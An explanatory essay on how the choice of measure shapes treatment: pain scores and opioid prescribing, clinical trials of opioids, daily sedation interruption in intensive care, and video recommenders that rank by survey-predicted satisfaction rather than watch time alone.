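A pain score leads to relief only if a nurse asks for it, a prescriber reads it, the treatment suits the pain, and the patient takes it. At the clinic, staff seem to have recorded the score and stopped there. At the cancer centre, staff had written instructions linking the score to an opioid, and they kept measuring and treating until the score came down. The same scale can therefore lead to overtreatment in one place and have no effect in another, depending on what staff must do when the score is high.

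That reading is plausible, but the studies don't prove it, because the hospitals differed in other ways. Narasimhaswamy and colleagues' hospital also had rules for reacting to pain, which made no visible difference. The studies measured different things, too. Even at the higher rate that Vila and colleagues found, 300 clinic visits would probably include no oversedation reactions, so the clinic's records can't rule out rare harms.

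### When the patient holds the button

Patient-controlled analgesia does not use a pain score. In *Patient Controlled Analgesia*, Grass (2005) describes a programmable pump that delivers a preset dose of opioid, usually into a vein, when the patient pushes a button. Further presses then have no effect for a set time, typically several minutes, so that she feels the effect of one dose before she can have another.

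With a pump like this, the patient decides for herself when she has had enough pain relief. She presses the button when the pain bothers her more than the nausea or grogginess does, so nobody has to work out what a pain score of 6 means for her. The pump also protects her against overdose. If she has had too much, she falls asleep and can't press the button, and the level of the drug in her blood drops until she wakes. Staff at the cancer centre recorded sedation but often failed to act on it, whereas with this pump the sedation itself would stop the dosing.

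The protection is incomplete. Some pumps also run a continuous background infusion, which continues while the patient sleeps. A dose can keep taking effect for some time after she presses the button, and a patient with sleep apnoea, whose breathing already falters at night, has less margin for error. This is why, under the Florida instructions, nurses check sedation every hour at first, even though the patient controls the pump.

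The safeguard disappears if anyone other than the patient presses the button. *Spouse-Controlled Analgesia* (Wakerlin and Larson, 1990) reported an early case in which a patient became dangerously oversedated after their spouse operated the pump. In 2004 the Joint Commission warned in an alert about "PCA by proxy" that well-meaning relatives and staff had caused oversedation, slowed breathing and death by pressing the button for patients.

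For example, a daughter sitting by her father's bed after his operation might hear him moan in his sleep and press the button on his pain pump to spare him from waking in pain. He becomes quieter, which looks like relief, and she presses again the next time he stirs. The pump still spaces out the doses, but its settings also rely on patients to stop pressing the button when they are too sedated, and the daughter is awake and can keep pressing it.

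Case reports like these show that the failure can happen and how, but not how often, because nobody writes up the cases in which a relative pressed the button without causing harm. Anghelescu and colleagues (2005) reviewed patients at a children's cancer hospital where parents or nurses pressed for children who couldn't do it themselves, and found that serious complications were rare. But those proxies had been chosen and taught, and staff monitored the children closely. Banning proxies entirely would replace overtreatment with undertreatment, because patients too young or too weak to press would go without medication. The most important thing for a proxy to learn is to check that the patient is awake before pressing.

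A video feed that plays the next video automatically is more like the background infusion than the button, because it keeps playing after the viewer falls asleep unless the operator checks whether anyone is awake.

### Did satisfaction surveys push doctors to prescribe?

Hospitals also had a financial reason to care what patients said about pain. The federal survey of hospital patients asked how often their pain had been well controlled and how often staff had done everything they could to help with it. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, based a small part of its hospital payments on the answers, and many doctors feared this rewarded them for handing out opioids.

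Hospitals had very little Medicare money at stake in their pain scores. In 2017 Medicare made 2% of its basic hospital payments depend on performance. A quarter of that depended on patients' ratings, and pain was one of eight topics in the ratings, so the pain questions determined roughly 0.06% of the payments. But some hospitals also linked doctors' pay to satisfaction scores, and those doctors may have felt much more pressure than such a small percentage would create.

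Critics of the surveys often cite *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton and colleagues, 2012), which followed a national sample of 51,946 adults. The most satisfied quarter spent about 9% more on prescription drugs than the least satisfied quarter and were somewhat more likely to go into hospital. They were also 26% more likely to die during the follow-up, after adjustment for their health and other characteristics.

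The study provides little support for the conclusion that doctors please patients with treatment that harms them. Its satisfaction questions covered how well doctors listened and explained things, and health care overall, but not pain or opioids. Illness might also explain the results, because seriously ill people see more of their doctors, may come to like them, take more drugs and die sooner. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for the illnesses and health ratings that people reported, and the link between satisfaction and mortality remained when they left out the sickest people, but no survey records everything a doctor knows about how ill someone is.

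Manary and colleagues (2013), in *The Patient Experience and Health Outcomes*, replied that ratings are informative when they concern a particular episode of care and patients give them soon afterwards. They cited research in which hospitals with better ratings had better clinical results. That research was also observational, and a well-run hospital may be both pleasant and safe without either causing the other. The disagreement is partly about what patients are rating, since a general opinion of their doctors over a year may relate to health differently from a judgment of last week's operation.

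Schwartz and colleagues (2014) tested the link with painkillers more directly by comparing satisfaction scores from 4,749 emergency patients at two hospitals with records of the drugs staff had given them. About half had received a painkiller and 30% an opioid, and neither was associated with higher satisfaction. However, the study could include only patients who returned a survey, and patients who get opioids tend to be in worse pain to begin with, which could hide a real effect.

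Refusing a request may lower a doctor's ratings more than simply not giving a drug. Jerant and colleagues (2018) found that patients rated their doctor lower after visits in which the doctor refused a request for pain medication, a referral or a laboratory test, so the effect isn't limited to opioids. Both results could be true if most emergency patients don't mind which painkiller they get, but the few who ask for an opioid and are refused are annoyed. A doctor who worries about her ratings would then be under pressure to agree in the consultations where refusing is most likely to be right.

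Starting in 2018, Medicare no longer used the pain questions to set hospital payments. It said it knew of no scientific study linking the scores to opioid prescribing, but wanted to remove any perceived incentive. Medicare replaced the questions with ones about whether staff had talked with patients about their pain, then removed those in 2019. Prescribing drugs was a harder way to raise scores on the replacement questions, but a hospital could score well on them while its patients were still in pain.

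### How far the campaign caused the opioid crisis

In April 2016 a group of doctors, health officials and consumer advocates asked the Joint Commission to re-examine its standards, which they thought were contributing to overprescribing. The American Hospital Association (2016) reported Baker's answer five days later. His main evidence was a graph of the opioid prescriptions that American pharmacies filled from 1991 to 2013. Prescriptions had been rising for ten years before the standards came out in 2001, and if the growth sped up at all, it did so around 1997 or 1998. In a later letter, Baker attributed the faster growth to OxyContin, a slow-release opioid that regulators approved in 1995, and to the aggressive marketing that followed.

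The timing is evidence against the claim that the 2001 standards started the rise. It is a much weaker defense of the campaign as a whole, because Campbell gave his speech in 1996, just before the growth may have sped up. A steady trend after 2001 also doesn't show that the standards had no effect. Prescribing might have levelled off without them, and we can't tell from one country's data whether it would have.

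The marketing and the campaign are also hard to separate. *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse* reports that the Joint Commission promoted educational material that was funded by drug companies or written by people on their payroll. According to *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis*, the industry used the "fifth vital sign" slogan to justify its marketing and deliberately sought customers among veterans in pain. If a doctor prescribed more after a drug-company-funded course that presented pain as a neglected vital sign, there is no sensible way to divide the responsibility between the marketing and the campaign. *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain* concludes that the campaign alone can't account for the growth in oxycodone sales, but the campaign could still have caused most of it or very little.

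Economists have had more success estimating the effect of the marketing, because it varied from state to state. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert and colleagues (2022) compared the few states that required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on special triplicate forms with the rest. The maker of OxyContin expected poor sales in those few states and marketed it less there. Their overdose deaths grew much more slowly than in other states, even long after they had abolished the forms. The vital-sign campaign was nationwide, so there is no comparable group of states without it. Estimating its effect would require hospitals that adopted it at different times for reasons unrelated to their prescribing, ideally in an order chosen by lottery.

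### Changing the standards, and stopping too fast

The Joint Commission had already narrowed its rule in 2009, when it stopped requiring most hospitals to assess pain in every patient, though Baker concedes that some kept doing so. The larger change came in 2018. In *Pain assessment and management standards for hospitals* (2017), the Joint Commission told hospitals that numerical scales alone are inadequate for monitoring pain. Staff must also record side effects, risk factors and what the patient can do. Just after abdominal surgery, the goal might be to take a breath without excessive pain, and a few days later, to walk to the bathroom.

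Hospitals also have to monitor patients at high risk of harm from opioids, although the Joint Commission admits no controlled trial has shown how best to do this. Its *Pain assessment and management standards for critical access hospitals* (2018) extended much the same rules to small rural hospitals and surgical clinics a year later. *Cancer pain assessment and management* describes a wider US movement to stop treating pain scores as a measure of good care.

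Many clinicians went from prescribing too many opioids to stopping them too suddenly. In a 2016 guideline, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to avoid raising doses above the equivalent of 90 mg of morphine a day, or to justify doing so carefully. Some insurers, states and clinics treated this as a limit and made patients who had taken higher doses for years reduce them quickly. Dowell, Haegerich and Chou (2019), who wrote the guideline, objected in *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* that it did not support abrupt reductions. The FDA warned the same year that patients whose doctors had suddenly stopped or cut their opioids had suffered withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and distress, and that some had killed themselves.

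Agnoli and colleagues (2021) used insurance and Medicare Advantage claims to follow 113,618 people on stable, fairly high opioid doses. After a doctor began reducing the dose, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 in periods without a reduction. For mental health crises, such as severe depression or a suicide attempt, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3. Faster reductions were associated with higher risks.

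Oliva and colleagues (2020) studied 1.4 million veterans who had received opioids in 2013. Those who stopped taking them were more likely to die of an overdose or by suicide than those who continued. The risk was about 1.7 times as high if they had taken opioids for a month or less, and nearly seven times as high if they had taken them for more than 400 days.

Doctors may stop a patient's opioids because the patient is drinking heavily, buying extra pills or becoming depressed, all of which are dangerous whether or not the prescription continues. Claims and medical records capture these problems poorly, so some of the excess deaths would probably have happened anyway. The link between faster dose cuts and worse outcomes in Agnoli and colleagues' data makes it more likely that the reduction itself does some harm, but doctors may also cut the dose faster when they are alarmed about a patient.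 Even if stopping caused none of the deaths, the records show that the months afterward are dangerous, and a clinic that closes the case when the prescription ends won't see what happens to the patient during that time.

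## What clinical trials show about relief and dose

Doctors tend to give more opioids to patients in more pain, so hospital records alone can't show how much relief the drugs produce. A randomised trial can, because it assigns patients to treatments at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In such trials, opioids have relieved several common kinds of pain no better than milder drugs or a placebo.

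### A year on opioids or on other painkillers

The SPACE trial, reported in *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function* (Krebs, Gravely and colleagues, 2018), compared opioids with non-opioid drugs for long-lasting pain. It recruited 240 patients from veterans' clinics in and around Minneapolis. All had moderate to severe pain from a bad back or an arthritic hip or knee, despite taking painkillers. Half were to take opioids, starting with drugs such as morphine or oxycodone, and half were to take non-opioid drugs, starting with paracetamol or anti-inflammatories.

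In both groups, a pharmacist worked out with each patient what they wanted to be able to do, checked on them monthly at first, and changed the drug or dose until their pain and daily life improved.

| | Opioid group | Non-opioid group |
|---|---|---|
| Interference of pain with daily life, at the start (0–10) | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| The same after a year | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Pain, at the start (0–10) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
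| The same after a year | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Pain at least 30% lower after a year | 41% | 54% |
| Side effects after a year, from a list of 19 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Opioids improved people's daily functioning no more than the other drugs did, and they caused about twice as many side effects. Pain was slightly worse in the opioid group. The difference was statistically significant but only half the size that Krebs and colleagues had said would matter to patients, so it is better evidence that opioids had no advantage than that they made pain worse.

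Patients knew which drugs they were taking, which is normally a serious weakness in a trial that relies on self-reports. But beforehand they had rated opioids as more effective than the alternatives (7.8 out of 10 against about 5.7), so their expectations should have favoured the opioids.

Patients in SPACE's non-opioid group tried nearly four study drugs each on average, while those in the opioid group tried fewer than two, so some of the non-opioid group's improvement may be due to persistent trial and error. Opioid doses were fairly low. The trial capped them at the equivalent of 100 mg of morphine a day, and in any three-month period fewer than 15% of the opioid group averaged 50 mg or more. A clinic that raised the dose until the pain went away would have gone higher. Krebs and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of back pain trials in which larger doses brought more relief, but too little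 to make a real difference to patients.

The trial was too small to measure rare harms such as overdose. It also excluded people already on long-term opioids, so it does not justify taking the drugs away from them.

### Six weeks of oxycodone or a placebo

New pain might respond better than pain that has lasted for months. *Opioid analgesia for acute low back pain and neck pain* (Jones, Day and colleagues, 2023) describes the OPAL trial of 347 people in Sydney whose back or neck pain had begun within the previous 12 weeks. All got standard care, such as advice to stay active. Half also got slow-release oxycodone, up to 20 mg a day, and the other half got identical placebo tablets.

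After six weeks, average pain was 2.78 out of 10 with the opioid and 2.25 with the placebo. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), but the data are compatible with a difference of between zero and about one point in the placebo's favour, so the opioid is unlikely to have reduced average pain at six weeks. Physical functioning did not differ between the groups.

About a third of each group reported an adverse event, but constipation was more common with the opioid (7.5% against 3.5%). *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* adds that a year later 20% of the opioid group were at risk of misusing opioids, compared with 10% of the placebo group. The trial measured this risk with a questionnaire, so these figures are not rates of actual misuse.

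Under the analysis plan for the *OPAL* trial (Jones, Lin and colleagues, 2022), patients stopped treatment once their pain had been 0 or 1 for three days in a row, or after six weeks at most. Three pain specialists object in *Opioid Analgesia for Acute Low Back Pain and Neck Pain* (Rasouli, Narouze and Shanthanna, 2024) that this meant giving a strong drug for mild pain. They also think slow-release opioids were the wrong choice for new pain. Only 58% of patients reported how much they took, and only half of those took at least 80% of the prescribed amount.

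Skipped tablets could hide a benefit, but they wouldn't explain why the opioid group did slightly worse. The timing is a bigger limitation. About 70% of people with new back pain recover within six weeks anyway, so a comparison at six weeks is weak evidence of whether the drug made the first few nights easier. Henry Barry, a professor at Michigan State University, notes that the trial reported only average changes, which could conceal a minority who responded well. Rasouli and colleagues accept that opioids shouldn't be the usual treatment for this kind of pain, but would allow a short, low-dose course for some patients when nothing else has worked.

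### Going home after surgery without opioids

Reported rates of opioid prescribing at discharge after surgery are 80% to 95% in North America but no more than 5% in the Netherlands.

Prescribing fewer opioids doesn't seem to leave patients in more pain, at least after less extensive operations. In 47 randomised trials with 6,607 patients, those sent home with opioids had almost the same pain the next day as those sent home with only other treatments. The average difference was 0.01 on a 10-point scale, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point either way. The opioid groups were 4.5 times as likely to vomit, and also had more nausea, constipation, dizziness and drowsiness.

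Most of these trials were of low quality. They covered minor and moderate operations, many of them dental, but no major surgery, so a surgeon could reasonably rely on them after removing a wisdom tooth but not part of a bowel.

*Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge* followed 4,273 surgical patients in 25 countries for a week after they went home. Those prescribed opioids reported more severe pain, were more likely to seek medical help for side effects, and were no more satisfied with their pain relief. Surgeons chose who got opioids and probably gave them to the patients they expected to be in the most pain, so the extra pain is weak evidence against the drugs, even though the researchers adjusted for other differences between patients.

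Researchers have also begun to test the size of the prescription. Yang (2025), in *Reduced opioids after total joint replacement surgery (REPAIRS)*, describes a pilot trial at a Sydney hospital in which patients went home after a hip or knee replacement with either 20 or 10 oxycodone tablets, alongside regular paracetamol and naproxen. The pilot was meant to test whether a full trial would be practical, so it can't show which amount is better.

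### Where opioids do help

These results are not a case against treating pain, since most patients in the comparison groups were getting other treatment for it. They also don't show that opioids don't work. *Impact of treatment duration on the effectiveness of opioid analgesia*, a 2026 meta-analysis of trials in arthritis and chronic back pain, found a clear benefit in short trials, which averaged under three weeks. About a third of patients in the comparison groups had meaningful pain relief, compared with nearly half of those on opioids, a relative increase of 42%. So about one in seven patients on opioids got relief they would not otherwise have had.

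In trials averaging about seven weeks, opioids had almost no benefit, though the estimate was imprecise. In the longest trials, slightly fewer patients had relief with opioids than without. The short and long trials studied different people, so this doesn't prove that the drugs' effect wears off. But it gives doctors reason to doubt that a good response in the second week means the patient still benefits in the third month.

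Another 2026 review, *Effectiveness of Opioids for Low Back Pain*, is more favourable. It found that opioids beat a placebo in most trials lasting 8 to 12 weeks, by varying amounts. The first review also included trials that compared opioids with other ways of managing pain, which helps explain the difference, since opioids can work better than a placebo without working better than the alternatives.

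None of these trials tested opioids in the first hours after major surgery or in people dying of cancer. Undertreatment is a much greater danger for these patients, and SPACE and OPAL are no reason to withhold opioids from them.

### Better assessment without less pain

If the drug matters less than expected, perhaps staff could achieve more by asking better questions. The hospital project mentioned earlier, in which more patients got prescriptions for painkillers but pain did not fall, was a controlled study of nearly 4,000 patients at Mount Sinai in New York (Morrison, Meier and colleagues, 2006). According to a US government summary, *An enhanced pain assessment scale and feedback to hospital nurses*, the hospital introduced its changes at different times in two matched sets of wards, so the researchers could compare wards with and without each change.

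Pallimed's *Improving pain management in the hospital* (2006) reports that nurses assessed pain 32% of the time with a single question, 64% with a four-part scale, and 85% with the scale and regular feedback on their patients' scores. The scale covered current pain, worst pain, relief, and whether the patient found the pain acceptable. Patients' pain didn't fall, even though the scale gave them a chance to say that their treatment wasn't good enough.

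HealthDay's *Pain Management Program Improves Pain Assessment* quotes the researchers' conclusion that future projects should try to change how physicians titrate opioids. Titrating a drug means starting with a modest dose, checking its effect, and adjusting it until the patient has enough relief or side effects rule out more. A doctor who prescribes a low dose and never revisits it improves the hospital's prescribing figures but may not help the patient much.

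This explanation is plausible, but the study did not really test it. The hospital installed a computer system that suggested suitable painkillers, but doctors could ignore it, so the study did not show what would happen if they titrated doses well. As Pallimed notes, average pain was already only about 1 on a 0-to-3 scale, which left little room for improvement.

### A score, an activity or the patient's own limit

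Titration needs an endpoint, and the choice of endpoint matters. The Florida cancer centre's oversedation rate doubled after it began treating to a pain score. OPAL also treated to a score, with a very demanding target. SPACE combined patients' individual goals with the *PEG scale*, which averages three ratings from 0 to 10: how bad the pain is, how much it interferes with enjoying life, and how much it interferes with general activity.

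Suppose one patient rates her pain 7 and both kinds of interference 2, while another rates his pain 4 and both kinds of interference 7. Her PEG score is 3.7 and his is 6. A clinic that looks only at pain would give her more treatment first, while one that uses the PEG scale would start with him. The scale still has all the weaknesses of a self-report, but it covers more of what patients want from treatment.

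A *personalised pain goal* is a pain level that the patient says she could live with, such as a 4. It allows for the large differences that van Boekel and colleagues found in what patients call acceptable. But patients who expect to suffer may set the goal too high, and those who expect no pain may set it lower than any safe dose can achieve.

These endpoints can conflict. A patient might rate her pain 5 the day after abdominal surgery and say she can tolerate it, but be unable to take a deep breath. A nurse following a rule to treat any score above 4 would give more medication. By the patient's own standard she needs no further treatment, but by the functional standard she does, because shallow breathing can lead to a chest infection. Even then, more opioid may be the wrong remedy, since it could slow her breathing further. Function can also be limited for reasons unrelated to pain, such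 as a stiff knee or low mood, and a nurse who kept raising the dose for those would be overtreating.

SPACE and OPAL can't show which endpoint is best, because each trial used the same one for both of its groups. *Influence of a New “Call-Out Algorithm” for Management of Postoperative Pain* (Dybvik, Skraastad and colleagues, 2017) tests this more directly. It compared three ways of deciding when nurses should call an anaesthetist in the first eight hours after surgery, and randomly assigned 1,152 patients in Kazakhstan and Russia. In one group, nurses were to call if the patient's pain score at rest was above 4. In another, they were to call if the patient scored 10 or more in total for pain at rest, pain when moving, alertness, nausea, circulation and breathing. In the third, nurses used their own judgment.

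The pain score led to 678 visits by anaesthetists, or about 1.6 per patient, compared with 1.3 for the combined score and 0.9 for nurses' judgment. Mobility and complication rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Patients in the combined-score group went home after 12.7 days on average, compared with 13.5 for the pain score and 14.2 for nurses' judgment.

The only significant difference in the main analysis was in the length of hospital stay, 12.7 days versus 14.2, and it is hard to believe that eight hours of monitoring shortened a stay by a day and a half. The groups at the Russian hospital also differed from the start in health and type of operation, which suggests that the random assignment went wrong. The number of visits is more informative because it shows that adding side effects to the score did not overwhelm doctors with calls. A nurse using the score would also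 notice a patient who was comfortable but dangerously drowsy.

### Pausing to see whether treatment is still needed

Staff can use an endpoint to decide when to stop increasing a dose, but it doesn't show whether a comfortable patient still needs the drug. She may be comfortable because of the drug or because the problem has passed. This is hardest to judge in intensive care, where patients on breathing machines often get a continuous infusion of sedatives, and a sedated patient lies quietly whether she needs the sedation or not.

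In *Daily Interruption of Sedative Infusions in Critically Ill Patients Undergoing Mechanical Ventilation*, Kress, Pohlman and colleagues (2000) tested stopping the sedative and morphine once a day for a randomly chosen group of patients at a Chicago hospital, starting two days after enrolment. A research nurse watched each patient until they woke or became distressed. Patients counted as awake if they did three of four things: open their eyes when spoken to, follow someone with their eyes, squeeze a hand and stick out their tongue. A doctor then decided whether the patient still needed the drugs. If so, staff restarted them at half the previous rate and adjusted from there.

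The 68 patients whose sedation was paused daily spent a median of 4.9 days on the breathing machine, compared with 7.3 days for the 60 whose doctors paused it only when they saw fit. The daily-pause group also left intensive care three and a half days sooner. They were awake at some point on 86% of the days they received sedation, compared with 9% in the other group, so doctors could examine them and ordered fewer brain scans. Deaths in hospital did not differ significantly.

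Pausing treatment gives staff a rough idea of how this particular person would be without it, which most helpers don't have. Halving the dose afterwards also matters, because staff must then give a new reason for any increase.

Girard and colleagues (2008) compared pauses in sedation plus a daily test of whether patients could breathe unaided with usual sedation plus the same test. HealthDay reports that, among the 336 patients, those who had the pauses breathed on their own for 14.7 of 28 days, compared with 11.6 for the others, and were less likely to die within a year.

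A larger trial found no benefit from daily pauses in sedation. Mehta, Burry and colleagues (2012), in *Daily Sedation Interruption in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Patients*, randomised 430 patients at 16 hospitals in Canada and the United States. The median time until patients came off the ventilator was seven days with or without the pauses. Patients with pauses received more sedatives and opioids per day, and their nurses reported a heavier workload.

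The comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement. In Mehta and colleagues' trial, nurses checked every patient's sedation hourly and adjusted the drugs to keep the patient calm but easy to rouse, so pausing the drugs revealed less overtreatment. In Chicago, the patients without scheduled pauses were hardly ever awake. *Sedation protocols versus daily sedation interruption*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the two approaches in deaths or in time on the machine. Frequent small adjustments seem to work about as well as stopping the drugs daily.

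Doctors had worried that patients would wake in distress during a pause and pull out their breathing tubes. In the Chicago trial, two patients with pauses and four without pulled out their tubes. In the larger trial, the rates were 4.7% with pauses and 5.8% without. These trials were too small to rule out a modest increase in these accidents. Staff also watched patients closely and restarted the drugs at once if a patient became agitated, so the figures don't show that an unsupervised pause is safe.

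A pause is informative only if the patient can show that she is suffering. Kress and colleagues did not stop sedation while a patient was on a drug that paralyses the muscles, because she could have woken in pain, unable to move. But a patient who has taken opioids for months may feel much worse during a pause because of withdrawal, and her distress could be mistaken for proof that the original pain is still there.

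## Recommender systems that aim at satisfaction or wellbeing

In an *A/B test*, a large video or social media company can randomly assign millions of users to two versions of a feed and have results within two weeks. The trials of sedation compared a few hundred patients at a time. The company mostly compares how much people use each version, because it records usage automatically. To learn whether users were glad of the time they spent, it has to ask them, and very few answer.

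### Why heavy use can go with little satisfaction

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even a company that cared only about its users' welfare would go wrong if it inferred what they want from what they do. They compare such a company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping he'll take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. Inferring preferences from behaviour is known as the *inversion problem*.

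In their model, a person has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the item in front of her, and a considered side, which looks ahead and knows what else she could be doing. If a video grips the impulsive side, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay.

Suppose she wants ten videos on average before she has had enough (the numbers are invented). Each of those is worth 1.5 times whatever else she would have done with the time, for a net gain of 0.5. Any video after that is worth nothing to her, so watching it is a net loss of 1. If p is the chance that she continues automatically from one video to the next, she will watch p / (1 − p) unwanted videos on average.

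| Chance that a video carries her on | Videos per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | +1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

In the last row she would be better off not opening the app, and the side of her that deliberates can foresee this, so she stops opening it. The change happens at a chance of about 0.83. If a company gradually made its videos more gripping, visits would lengthen from 10 videos to 15 and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

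A visit of 14 videos is also ambiguous. If the company had found better videos, so that she wanted to watch 14 and stopped there, her net benefit would be 7 instead of 1, but the visit would be just as long.

The model shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. It also assumes that her considered side is right about what is good for her, which someone who enjoys an idle evening might dispute. But some company data fit the pattern. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, along with public and leaked evidence. In one experiment, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other poor material for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted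 "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's.

Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. In both cases, a test that short would have favoured the feed that people ended up using less. Neither result proves that impulses were responsible, since people may just need time to notice that a feed has got worse.

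### Turning a few answers into a goal

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already asking users about individual posts or videos. To turn the answers into a goal, a company shows a question after a random sample of video viewings. It then trains a model to predict the answer from what it knows about the viewer and the video. It runs the model on every video it might show to any user, including the vast majority who never saw the question, and adds the prediction to the formula that ranks the videos.

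Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in Facebook's short-video feed in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers reduce the answers to two categories and train a small model to predict them, using the main ranking system's existing predictions as inputs.

The model has to generalise from very few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those questions. The company therefore gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

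Suppose a feed ranks two videos. It used to score each one by predicted minutes watched, and now adds to that score 5 times the predicted chance that the viewer would call the video satisfying (the numbers are invented).

| Video | Predicted minutes | Predicted chance of satisfaction | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank compilation | 6 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Guitar lesson | 4 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

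The guitar lesson moves ahead because the operator has decided that guaranteed satisfaction is worth five minutes of watching. With any weight below 4, the pranks would have stayed on top. The operator can't get this weight from the survey. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed way to find even the weights that keep the most users, which is an easier problem than finding the weights best for users. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a system that learns how to combine short-term predictions to increase long-term satisfaction, but somebody still has to choose how to measure long-term satisfaction.

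Survey non-response can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the true satisfaction rates are 30% for the pranks and 80% for the guitar lesson, but satisfied viewers answer the survey 4% of the time and dissatisfied viewers only 1%. Of every 1,000 people asked about the pranks, 12 satisfied and 7 dissatisfied viewers reply, so satisfaction appears to be 63%. For the lesson it appears to be 94%. The scores become 9.2 for the pranks and 8.7 for the lesson.

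Companies try to correct for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, does this using age, region, activity and time on the platform. The correction works if people who are alike in these ways are equally likely to reply whatever they thought of the video. It would not help in the example, where people's opinion of the video determines whether they reply. Kuaishou also shows its question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it gets no answers from people who swiped away at once. Meta's survey included people who skipped the video.

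The prediction can also be wrong for a particular viewer. If the model put her chance of liking the lesson at 0.69 instead of 0.80, the pranks would rank higher. Errors of that size are likely. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. On Facebook Reels, 37% of the videos that a model identified as matching a viewer's interests did not match them, compared with about 52% for the rules it replaced.

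Bakhshi and colleagues reduce the damage by acting only on confident predictions. Their formula gives a video a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76. If the chance is below 0.38, the formula lowers the video's score in proportion to the shortfall. Videos in between keep their old scores. The guitar lesson would get the boost and the pranks a small penalty.

Meta and Kuaishou both report that survey-based ranking increased satisfaction and use, at least in the short run. In Meta's test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. In a seven-day test in two parts of Kuaishou's app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by 0.6% and 0.5%.

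The gains in satisfaction are weaker evidence than they look, because both companies judged the new ranking by the same question they had trained it on. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training to see how well its model predicts them, but this doesn't test whether the question was a good one. Testing that would take a *held-out measure*, which the company uses only for checking, such as whether people are glad the next morning that they watched.

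The choice of survey question can change what a recommender aims for. Bakhshi and colleagues collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each of three questions. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve predictions of whether someone would come back the next day, and neither did answers to the question about interests. Asking how likely people were to return for more posts like this one raised the predictions' accuracy from 78% to 83%, so that question went into the ranking formula. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by only 0.03%, but "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

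This is a reasonable choice for a company that wants people to come back. But someone may expect to return either because she enjoys the feed or because she knows she can't keep away from it. Similarly, the guest at the party could truthfully predict that he would eat more chips.

### YouTube, Facebook and X

YouTube at first treated a click as a sign of satisfaction. It found that people clicked on misleading titles and left disappointed, so in 2012 it added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time did not always reflect satisfaction either. YouTube's head of recommendations at the time, Cristos Goodrow, admitted in 2021 that he too had stayed up late watching random videos. To account for this, the company asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on those rated four or five as "valued watchtime". An early report by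 Arab News says the aim was to prevent people from feeling bad after hours of uninspired programmes.

In 2025, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said that the company uses likes, dislikes and survey responses to understand how viewers feel about the time they spend on YouTube, according to Search Engine Journal. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet policy, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of wellbeing. Both could be right, since YouTube could use survey responses but give them little weight. YouTube says that its system has no set formula and that the importance of each signal varies from person to person, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how much weight surveys get.

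Facebook made a much bigger change in 2018, when its main feed began to favour posts likely to lead to "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations in the comments. Cunningham and colleagues collected the results from internal documents. Compared with users who kept the old ranking, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing after six months. According to a 2019 document, the change had insignificant or barely significant effects on users' satisfaction with the feed and on whether it showed people who mattered to them.

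The problem may have been that Facebook was still counting behaviour, and a comment can be kind or hostile. In 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares as a reason to promote political posts. It now ranks Reels slightly higher or lower based on how it predicts people would answer a survey about them. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* (2026) says that its models and their inputs change frequently, so even a recent description may soon be out of date.

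X, formerly Twitter, has the most ambitious goal of the three. Telangana Today's *Elon Musk says X will open its algorithm to public* (2026) quotes Musk, X's owner, as saying the aim is to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app* reports his earlier complaint that negative posts increased the total time people spent on X but not their unregretted time.

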